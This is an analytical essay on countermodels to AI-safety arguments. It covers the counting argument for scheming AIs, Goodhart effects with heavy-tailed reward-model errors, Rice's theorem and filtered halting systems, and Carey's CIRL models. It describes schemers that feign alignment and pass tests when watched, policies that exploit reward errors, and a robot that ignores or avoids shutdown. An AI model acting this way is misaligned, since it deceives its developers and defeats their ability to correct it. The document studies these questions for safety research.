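Power-seeking theorems rely on counting goals, and people also count goals to predict whether an AI system will deceive its developers. A system is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power for aims of its own. According to the counting argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, an honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well keeps its developers from changing that goal. Among the possible systems that score well, schemers therefore outnumber honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer.

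### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks always overfit, which means that they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trains on 992 questions. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

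19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of them are useless. One picked at random would have about a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of getting ten particular new questions right. Yet networks trained on this problem do learn to add.

Networks can represent the useless functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing scores 50%. They were often close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

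This is a parallel argument, about overfitting rather than scheming. It can serve as a countermodel because both arguments use the same rule: if most of the systems that fit the training data have some property, training will probably produce a system with that property. The addition example specifies the possible functions, the training data and the result, and it makes the rule's premise true and its conclusion false, so the rule is invalid.

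We can also build a countermodel about scheming itself. Suppose ten possible systems score well, nine of them schemers, and training produces each schemer with a probability of 1% and the honest system with a probability of 91%. Schemers outnumber honest systems nine to one, but the probability of getting a schemer is only 9%. In general,

P(schemer) = N_s · w_s / (N_s · w_s + N_h · w_h),

where N_s and N_h are the numbers of schemers and honest systems, and w_s and w_h are the average probabilities that training produces any particular one of each. Counting provides only N_s and N_h. The missing premise is that training doesn't favour honest systems enough to make up for their smaller number.

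One way to fill the gap is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle and we draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random" line has no definite meaning until we specify how it is drawn, and the same is true of a "random" AI system.

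### Counting with weights

The best reply is that defenders of the counting argument should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, instead of functions. Evan Hubinger, one of those defenders, made this point with data points that lie on a straight line. Many programs draw that line, since a programmer can take the shortest one and add any amount of irrelevant code. A count of functions would include the line only once, but would include many ways to memorise the points.

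In the addition example, storing the 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits. Suppose a program has room for 20,000 bits and a rule for addition takes 1,000. Memorising leaves 6,000 bits free to take any value, while the rule leaves 19,000, so 2^13,000 times as many programs use the rule as memorise the answers. Counted this way, networks that generalise outnumber those that memorise, which matches how real networks behave.

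Byrnes argues in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are therefore two sides of the same argument. A simple design leaves more bits free, and so has more versions. He thinks this still favours schemers, because "pursue whatever goal is written here" is a shorter specification than "be helpful", and an arbitrary goal can fill the gap. Suppose that specifying helpfulness takes g bits, which a schemer can fill with anything, and that scheming takes d extra bits of machinery for deceiving people. Schemers then outnumber honest systems by a factor of

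2^(g − d).

With g = 500 and d = 100, the factor is 2^400, but if d is 600, it is 2^100 in favour of the honest systems. Byrnes expects d to matter little for a powerful AI, because it would already be able to plan and deceive. Belrose and Pope expect training to disfavour scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. Nobody has measured g or d for a real network. As Carlsmith complains, discussions of simplicity are often vague about the kind of simplicity involved and how training selects for it.

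Byrnes's calculation also assumes that a system has a separate place for its goal, which could hold one goal as easily as another. Belrose and Pope doubt this, and they describe a hospital program as a countermodel to a related claim, that a system will creatively pursue whatever objective its internal search uses. The program gets N plans from a language model, estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit for each, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is enormous, they expect it to pick a plan that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, although blackmail might prevent lawsuits. The claim needs the further premise that the internal score rewards such schemes. That might be true of a more capable system that could predict how its plans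 would turn out, so the example doesn't rule out scheming.

Another reader asked what counting adds once the weights determine the conclusion, and described a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all possible estimates of its bias are wrong, but an estimate near 60% is very likely to be right. The reader also mentioned an experiment in which an agent learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it had to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in about 2% of training levels was enough to make the agent seek the coin. The agent learned this intended rule even though countless other rules also fitted those levels.

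Good test scores show that counting functions is a bad way to predict the result of training, but they are weak evidence that a very capable system is honest. An overfitted network fails on new examples, so a test can catch it, but a capable schemer would pass the same test by giving the right answers whenever it thought its developers were watching. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parallel with overfitting can't support such a low figure, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers, so the figure has to rest on their claims about what training favours.

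Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument. He thinks a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. This version is harder to refute because it doesn't claim that scheming is probable. Belrose and Pope answer that people could once have said the same about overfitting. One reader replied that this would have been reasonable, because researchers had to develop methods to avoid overfitting.

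The same dispute resurfaced in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. A commenter argued that friendly goals take up a tiny part of the space of possible goals under almost any way of dividing it, unless someone builds a preference for them into the division. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA strings that would produce something as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produces clever animals with legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people actually train AI systems.

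*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests that developers guess which features of training produce signs of scheming, test those guesses where the signs are easy to see, and then train their systems without the features that produced them. These tests would measure what training favours, and so estimate the weights that the counting argument leaves out. The results would also need careful interpretation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers often neglected more mundane explanations of what the apes did. It accepts that theoretical arguments give researchers a reason to look for scheming, but this is a weaker claim than predicting that they will find it.

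### Proxies with ordinary errors

Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they train systems on a proxy, such as clicks or people's ratings. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good when people make it a target. A strong version is that optimising any imperfect proxy hard enough destroys the true value it was meant to track.

Let V be the true value of an option, X the error in measuring it, and U = V + X the proxy score. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and the same variance. Among options with a proxy score of t, the expected true value is

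E[V | U = t] = t/2.

V and X have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so their expected values are equal. The expected values add up to t, so each is t/2.

Selecting harder therefore raises the expected true value for as long as better-scoring options exist. If V and X both have a variance of 1, the best-scoring of 10 random options has an expected true value of about 1.1. This rises to about 2.3 with 1,000 options and 3.4 with a million. Choosing by V directly would give 4.9 from the million, so the error reduces the value obtained, and the gap between the score and the true value keeps growing. But the expected true value never falls. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is still t/10. This is a countermodel to the strong claim, which is missing a premise about what kind of error the proxy has.

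### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies heavy-tailed error as one kind that makes the gain vanish. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not, since a few people are thousands of times richer than average but nobody is twice as tall as average.

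Suppose half of all answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1). The error is at least 1, and the probability that it is x or more is 1/x³. The expected value of an answer depends on the minimum score we demand:

| Minimum score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

With a minimum score of 2, every good answer passes, but a bad answer passes only if its error is at least 3, which happens once in 27 cases. With a minimum of 100, a good answer needs an error of at least 99 and a bad one at least 101. These are almost equally likely, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. If the error were normally distributed with a variance of 1, a minimum of 3 would raise the expected value of a passing answer to 0.997.

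Kwa and colleagues prove this more generally for independent value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value falls back to its average as the minimum score rises. The difference between the tails is essential, because if V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, the symmetry argument still gives t/2. Even when the expected value falls back to its average, the result is no worse than choosing at random, so "destroys the gain" would be more accurate than "destroys the true value".

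Their main interest is in how developers train language models on human feedback. The developers first train a reward model to predict people's ratings. They then train the language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which compares the new probabilities P with the original ones Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

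This penalty may not keep errors in the reward model from doing much harm if those errors are heavy-tailed, although many people hope it will. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers earns a reward of 1,000 or more. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15. Suppose also that one in 10¹⁸ of the original model's answers earns a million or more. A model that gives one of those in every 100,000 answers gains just as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003. This second model behaves like the original nearly all the time, so its answers are hardly any better on average. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist whenever the original rewards are heavy-tailed, but the proof doesn't show whether training would find one.

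They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of text sequences. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for text that would receive unusually high rewards. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.026. These models therefore showed little sign of the catastrophic case, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and later reward models may differ.

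Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe, because the error may depend on the true value. In a simplified version of one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, half of all answers are worth 0 and have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other half have normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 and no error. The error averages 0 at every true value, and neither the values nor the errors are heavy-tailed. Yet an answer that scores above 10 almost certainly comes from the worthless half, because 10 is five standard deviations above the mean in that half and ten in the other. Other researchers had found that training harder on small reward models eventually lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and value explains that result.

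Capping the reward removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give a trading program no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Proxies that leave something out

In the normal case, the system only selects among existing options. A powerful system can also create new ones, and may raise its proxy score by using up something the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person cares about and a robot whose proxy includes fewer than L of them. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing them all forever.

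Suppose a recommendation system controls clicks, x, and community well-being, y, and that x + y can't exceed 10. The proxy counts only clicks, so the system drives well-being down to its lowest possible level, b, and uses everything it frees up to get clicks. How much this hurts depends on b and on the person's utility function:

| Final state | Utility if each shortage hurts more and more (−e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ) | Utility if clicks can replace well-being (x + y) |
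|---|---|---|
| Start: x = 5, y = 5 | −0.01 | 10 |
| b = 4: x = 6, y = 4 | −0.02 | 10 |
| b = 0: x = 10, y = 0 | −1 | 10 |
| b = −5: x = 15, y = −5 | −148 | 10 |

The last column is a countermodel to the claim that leaving out something people care about is always harmful. The row for b = 4 shows that the harm can also be small if well-being can't fall far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that both conditions matter. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. This is true of the middle column but not of the last, where the system can exchange well-being for clicks without limit and without loss. If the set is compact for every u, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute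 eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided the omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the set isn't always compact, this guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

This theorem is the best corrected version of the original claim, but it assumes that the robot can change every attribute and that nobody ever updates the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that dropping these assumptions changes the result. If the robot keeps the omitted attributes unchanged, and the proxy values the others correctly with the omitted ones at those levels, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Keeping a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged is very hard in practice, though. If the person updates the proxy often enough, a robot that works slowly and wastes nothing can make steady improvements. But a robot that wastes resources could sacrifice a huge amount of well-being for one extra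 click, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

A small error can be serious if the system can exploit it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for a step that is useful only as a means to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 but takes about 100 steps each time, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for each step spent at a useful stop on the way, the agent earns the most reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. Normally, a system has no such way to build its whole plan around a small error.

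### Rice's theorem and alignment

Some people argue that nobody can ever make AI safe. One version of the argument is that alignment is undecidable, so nobody can assure it. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably.

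The claim about alignment usually rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its code, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever prints the word "attack". Take any program M and any input i, and write a new program that first runs M on i without printing anything, then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if M eventually stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite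 of what it predicts.

Researchers disagree about which properties of AI the theorem covers. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses a different mathematical framework and concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether we can decide that a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. But even if the theorem does cover alignment, it doesn't follow that nobody can assure that an AI is aligned. A program that prints "no" and stops never prints "attack", and anyone can verify this by reading it. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, so the argument also depends on the premise that we will have to check programs we had no part in designing.

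### Systems built from checked parts

A program that only prints "no" is an edge case, because nobody wants it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more useful class of countermodels. These systems are all built from one finite set of parts that have a desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. Every such system therefore has the property, and there are infinitely many of them.

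Their main example concerns halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops, so any finite stack of layers also stops. If the inputs have L bits, an engineer could in principle run the network on all 2^L of them and check every output. Whether every output passes the check is therefore decidable, though for L = 1,000 the engineer would have to run about 10³⁰¹ inputs.

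Melo and colleagues avoid this work with a filter. They assume a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i and "false" otherwise. The judge checks each output the network produces, and the system replaces any rejected output with a dummy output that the judge accepts. Every output of the combined system is then acceptable according to J, however the network was trained. The proof covers a whole class of systems, some of which could be very capable.

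The guarantee can fail when a language model that stops after every answer is part of an agent that calls it in an endless loop, because the judge may never get a final output to check. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and a utility function, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), in which the time penalty C(t) eventually exceeds any reward. The counter guarantees that the agent stops, but the utility function does so only if the agent maximises it.

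The construction leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved. Melo and colleagues assume a judge that recognises acceptable outputs, but writing such a program is a large part of what people find difficult about alignment. The judge must also always finish, and there must be an acceptable dummy output for every input. A judge that looks at one output at a time may approve a series of steps that are harmless separately but harmful together, and one that rejects too much would make the system useless. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, and that checking it may take too long. The same method could also build a provably misaligned system.

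Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to them. He grants that a single halting system of fixed size can be decidable, but argues that a generally intelligent system will rewrite itself, so a guarantee must cover whatever it becomes next. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every way of rewriting it, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because the same problem applies to any supervisor able to check the first. He concludes that a system can be certified permanently as safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

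The proof again concerns arbitrary systems, so it may not apply to a restricted design. Suppose an agent can rewrite its network every night but cannot change its filter, its counter or the hardware they run on. Its behaviour can keep changing, and every output will still pass the judge. Gumbau Mezquita says such containment always gives something up, such as some of the system's freedom to rewrite itself, and that is true of this agent. The remaining disagreement is not about decidability but about how much capability the restriction removes and whether a real agent could get round it.

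His theorem remains a sound objection to the different plan of training any system and then relying on a universal checker to certify it. Melo and colleagues agree, and use the same theorem to argue that developers should build in guarantees from the start.

### A reassuring claim about deference

Countermodels also work against claims that AI will be safe. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is, and learns about it from the human's behaviour. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* works like this, and lets a rational human switch it off. Some readers conclude more generally that an AI that is uncertain about human values and learns them from people will accept correction.

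*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents several small models in which it doesn't. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and the robot uses the recommendation to update its beliefs about θ.

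In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, both better than 1. The robot is uncertain about θ and learns from the human, as CIRL requires, but nothing it learns can change its decision. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. The remaining 95% of cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does.

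Carey then adds a shutdown instruction, with shutdown worth 0. The faulty robot ignores it, because it believes that continuing is better whether θ is 0 or 1. It also assumes that the human occasionally makes random mistakes, so it can treat the instruction as one of them. He tries several remedies:

| Remedy | What the faulty robot does | Expected reward for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown | Shuts down when told | 0.9 with the best instructions |
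| The same, but the robot can avoid the state where shutdown is possible | Avoids that state | Negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | 0 |
| A reward equal to what it expects from continuing, if avoiding shutdown has a small cost | Allows shutdown | 0.9 with the best instructions |
| The same reward, if avoiding shutdown brings a small benefit | Avoids shutdown | Negative |

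The 0.9 comes from the case where the human asks for the safe action and then for shutdown. In 90% of cases the robot doesn't have the error and earns 1, and in the other 10% it is faulty, shuts down and earns 0. The last two rows differ only in whether avoiding shutdown leaves the robot slightly worse off or slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the button's parts.

The missing premise is that the robot's model of the human's reward is correct except where the robot knows it is uncertain. Earlier theorems about deference assumed that the robot would reach the right beliefs about θ, but Carey's robot doesn't. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem.

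A defender can answer that the robot should be uncertain about more things, including whether its reward function contains a sign error. That would repair this model, because a shutdown instruction would then be evidence of the error. Carey replies that no robot can reason about every possible mistake, and that it will resist correction of any mistake it leaves out. A related proposal has the robot obey during a trial period, and keep obeying afterwards if its model predicted the human's choices badly. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Its predictions look perfect throughout the trial, and afterwards it takes the bad action every time.

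More recent work has found a limit on learning even when the robot's model is correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a human who simply does what is best for a goal, without trying to teach the robot. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the human wants tea in particular or any hot drink. Someone who wants tea boils water, while someone who wants any hot drink is equally likely to boil water or warm some milk. Seeing the human boil water raises the robot's belief in tea only to

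1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3,

even though the human has made no mistake. In this situation, the human would have to choose actions partly for what they reveal.

Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 himself, so his models don't show how often a real system would resist correction. They do refute the claim that learning human values guarantees deference, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites them for the modest conclusion that a system may resist if its uncertainty is badly specified. CIRL's defenders still hold the weaker claim that a robot with a sufficiently accurate model has a reason to defer. Carey wants a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, which would work despite large errors elsewhere, and he thinks researchers could describe such a system within CIRL. Engineers would still have to make sure that the rest of the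 system had no reason to remove the module.

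## When a countermodel is decisive and when it is an edge case

A countermodel is decisive if it refutes the claim that the larger argument needs, and an edge case if the argument still holds without the part it refutes. Carey's faulty robot is decisive against the claim that an AI that learns human values will always accept correction, but it may be an edge case for the claim that such an AI usually will.

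### Claims about all cases and claims about most

A single counterexample, such as a twitching robot, can refute a claim about all coherent agents. Refuting a claim about most of them requires a large class of counterexamples, such as Turner's agents with utilities over whole histories. Defenders can reasonably weaken "all" to "most", but they must then weaken their conclusion too. For example, showing that more than half of possible agents would avoid shutdown doesn't show that an advanced AI is almost certain to do so.

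When a claim combines "every" with "some", their order affects its meaning. For example, every lock can have a key that opens it without any single key opening every lock. A dispute about Adam, the most popular algorithm for training neural networks, depended on this difference.

### Adam and the order of choices

Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error on one batch of examples after another. For a single number x, each batch has a slope g, which measures how steeply the error rises as x increases. Plain gradient descent moves x against the slope. Adam keeps running averages of the slope and of its square:

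m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then subtracts αm/√v from x, where α is the step size. Dividing by √v makes the moves smaller when recent slopes have been steep. The settings β₁ and β₂, which lie between 0 and 1, determine how long past slopes affect m and v.

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof that in the long run its average error approaches that of the best fixed x. In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof wrongly assumes α/√v never grows. It can grow when the contribution of an earlier steep slope to v fades.

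They also built a problem on which Adam fails. In it, x lies between −1 and 1, and the slopes repeat in the cycle C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. Over three batches the errors add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. With C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once v has settled into its cycle, the steep batch moves x left by 1.05 step sizes, and the other two move it right by 0.76 and 0.97. So x drifts right by 0.68 step sizes every three batches until it reaches +1, the worst point. This happens because the steep slope immediately raises v, which cancels most of the slope's own effect.

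"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" proves that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem (one with no local minima worse than the best answer) on which Adam does not converge to that answer. The usual settings, such as β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, fall in this range. Yet engineers kept using Adam successfully.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, traced the puzzle to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix the settings and then pick a problem on which Adam fails with them, whereas an engineer starts with a problem and then tunes the settings. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed class of problems, Adam gets close to a point where the overall slope is zero if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the class. How close it gets depends on how much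 the slope differs between batches.

The three-batch problem shows the same pattern. With β₁ = 0 throughout, x drifts as follows:

| Steep slope C | β₂ | Drift over three batches, in step sizes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.68 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.51 | Right |
| 2.005 | 0.99 | 0.002 | Wrong |
| 2.005 | 0.9999 | 0.003 | Right |

Raising β₂ rescues Adam each time, and lowering C towards 2 defeats it again. The two theorems therefore fit together:

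- For every choice of settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
- For every class of problems, there are settings with which Adam works.

The countermodel refutes a third claim, from the original proof, that one choice of settings works for every problem. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the later work, states that there is no contradiction with the earlier result. It also recommends raising β₂ when training goes badly, especially with small batches. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of settings on two standard image datasets, and the training error was about 1.4 times as large where both settings were low.

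The order of choices matters in the same way for the argument that nobody can check whether an AI is safe. Rice's theorem implies that every general checker gives a wrong answer for some program or never gives one, but not that some program defeats every checker. For any one program, either the checker that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right, although nobody may know which. Engineers who fix a design first and then write a checker for it make their choices in the same order as someone who tunes Adam for a given problem.

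Testers lose this advantage if the AI system moves last. A capable system that has studied a fixed test can choose its behaviour afterwards, so the relevant claim is the pessimistic one, that for every test some behaviour defeats it. Which theorem applies therefore depends on how people build and test the system.

### Small changes to the model

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proves that Adam still fails on the three-batch problem when each batch is drawn at random, with a one-in-three chance of the steep slope. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the batches coming in a fixed order. The proof covers every pair of settings, including those with β₁ ≥ √β₂ that the 2018 theorem left out, and never needs a slope steeper than 3. It also covers several related optimizers.

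The failure is robust but can be very mild. If C = 2 + δ, Adam's average error per batch ends up 2δ/3 above that of the best fixed answer. The gap is 0.67 when C = 3 but only 0.003 when C = 2.005. In this family of problems, C has to be closer to 2 when β₂ is nearer to 1, so the gap shrinks as the settings approach those engineers use.

The three agents that choose between "on" and "off" also differ in how robust they are to small changes in utility. The indifferent agent assigns both outcomes a utility of 1. If the utility of "on" rises to 1.001, the agent stays on and is no longer a countermodel. The agent that prefers off assigns 0 to "on" and 1 to "off", and it still goes off after any change of less than 0.5 to either number. The agent with a preferential gap also remains a countermodel after small changes, by definition.

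In Tarsney's tree, exactly half of random agents choose the more powerful position, which they reach by going down. If one percentage point of probability moves from outcome 2 to outcome 3 in the second of the two lotteries that going down offers, and utilities are uniform and independent, 50.5% of agents go down. The tree then no longer refutes the claim that more than half of agents choose the more powerful position. But it still refutes the claim that a clear majority do, which is the claim a forecast would need.

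If a small change in assumptions breaks a safety guarantee, that counts against the guarantee, and a critic doesn't have to show that the failing case is typical. For example, Carey's shutdown reward works if avoiding shutdown makes the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it makes the robot slightly better off. Engineers can't measure such small differences in advance, so a guarantee that depends on them provides little assurance.

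### How mathematicians answer counterexamples

Even if a countermodel is robust, a defender can say that the claim wasn't about cases like it. Mathematicians have long dealt with this reply. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) presents their experience as a discussion in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes.

The class is studying a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher gives a proof that starts by cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. The pupils then find solids that break the formula:

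| Solid | V − E + F |
|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 4 |
| Two pyramids joined only along an edge | 3 |
| A picture frame | 0 |
| A large cube with a smaller one on top | 3 |

A pupil called Delta answers that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. He redefines a polyhedron as a surface, so that the hollow cube counts as two polyhedra, one inside the other. Delta changes the definition again when someone produces the joined pyramids, and again for the picture frame. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Another pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to discover.

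The reply that a twitching robot isn't really an agent may be monster-barring too, but it can also be a fair correction. Kenton and colleagues' requirement that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects is fair because it gives a general account of agency, which excludes rocks and wind-up toys whether or not this helps anyone's argument about AI. Similarly, Shah's robot is outside Yudkowsky's subject if Yudkowsky was only ever describing agents that already want something.

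One way to test the new definition is to use it in every other step of the argument. Defining "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes" fails this test. Under that definition, coherent agents are goal-directed, but losses like the fruit trader's no longer show that capable agents are coherent. A defender who adopts the definition has moved the gap in the argument to the previous step, which is evasive if nobody mentions the move.

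In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta accepts the strange solids as exceptions and lists them. He says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher reminds him of the joined pyramids, so Beta adds those to the list. The teacher then asks how he can know that the list is complete. According to the historical footnotes, the mathematician Simon Lhuilier published a list of exceptions in 1812–13 and believed it complete, but he had missed the joined pyramids, which appeared in print only about twenty years later.

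Beta next restricts the formula to convex solids, which have no dents. The teacher objects that this may exclude too much, because many solids with dents also satisfy the formula. He also complains that Beta has stopped looking at the proof, and so can't explain why the formula should hold for convex solids.

A working forecast can reasonably list exceptions if people can recognise them without first checking whether the conclusion fails. In Turner's strategy game, for example, agents that dislike every resource throw their resources away, and anyone can exclude them by looking at their reward weights. "Capable agents seek power, except for those with unusual values" doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can tell which values are unusual until they see who seeks power. The other warning sign is a list of exceptions that grows with every objection while its author's confidence stays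 the same.

The teacher prefers to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. A picture frame can't be stretched flat after one face is cut out, so he restricts the formula to solids that can. The two stacked cubes pass that test but break a later step, because the large cube's top face is now a ring around the small cube. The proof requires a line drawn across a face to cut it in two, and a single line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge doesn't, so the teacher makes this requirement a condition too. Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation, a lemma being a smaller claim that a proof relies on. Its advantage is that each new condition explains why the old claim failed.

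Reddi and colleagues did something similar for Adam. The proof wrongly assumed that α/√v never grows, so they designed a variant, AMSGrad, that guarantees this by using the largest v so far. In the AI debate, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about proxies also states the conditions under which leaving something out of the proxy is sure to do harm.

Adding a condition to a theorem is always logically legitimate. Any evasion comes later, when people cite the revised theorem for cases that nobody has checked against the condition. Someone who applies Turner's theorem to a system trained partly to follow rules of conduct must first show that the system's goals are about states of the world.

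Lakatos describes one more reply, which he calls monster-adjustment. His pupils discuss a star-shaped solid called the urchin, which has 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, so the formula gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 instead of 2. A pupil called Rho insists that they are looking at it wrongly. If they count the triangular tips of the stars as the faces, the urchin has 32 corners, 90 edges and 60 faces, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. People do the same to Thornley's agent when they redescribe its outcomes as whole histories so that it counts as a utility maximiser. Another pupil, Alpha, accepts both ways of seeing the urchin but points out that it still refutes the formula under one of them. Thornley's agent likewise remains a counterexample under one description of its outcomes. A defender may choose either description but then has to keep to it throughout the argument.

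### What remains after a repair

A repaired claim may no longer support the larger argument. One way to check is to remove the original premise from the repaired argument and see whether the conclusion still follows.

One repair is to say that "coherent agents that care about outcomes in the world are goal-directed". This is almost as convincing without the word "coherent". Thornley's agent has no utility function over the things it trades, but if those things are outcomes in the world and it plans to get them, most people would call it goal-directed. Nearly all the support for the conclusion comes from the added premise that the agent cares about outcomes, so Shah's countermodel is decisive against the claim that coherence is what makes an AI goal-directed.

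The repaired claim about proxies fares better. Strong optimisation adds almost no true value if the proxy's error has a heavy tail and the true value has a lighter one. This result still needs the original premise of strong optimisation, because extreme errors would rarely matter without it. The worry now applies to fewer cases, and researchers can test whether real reward models are among them.

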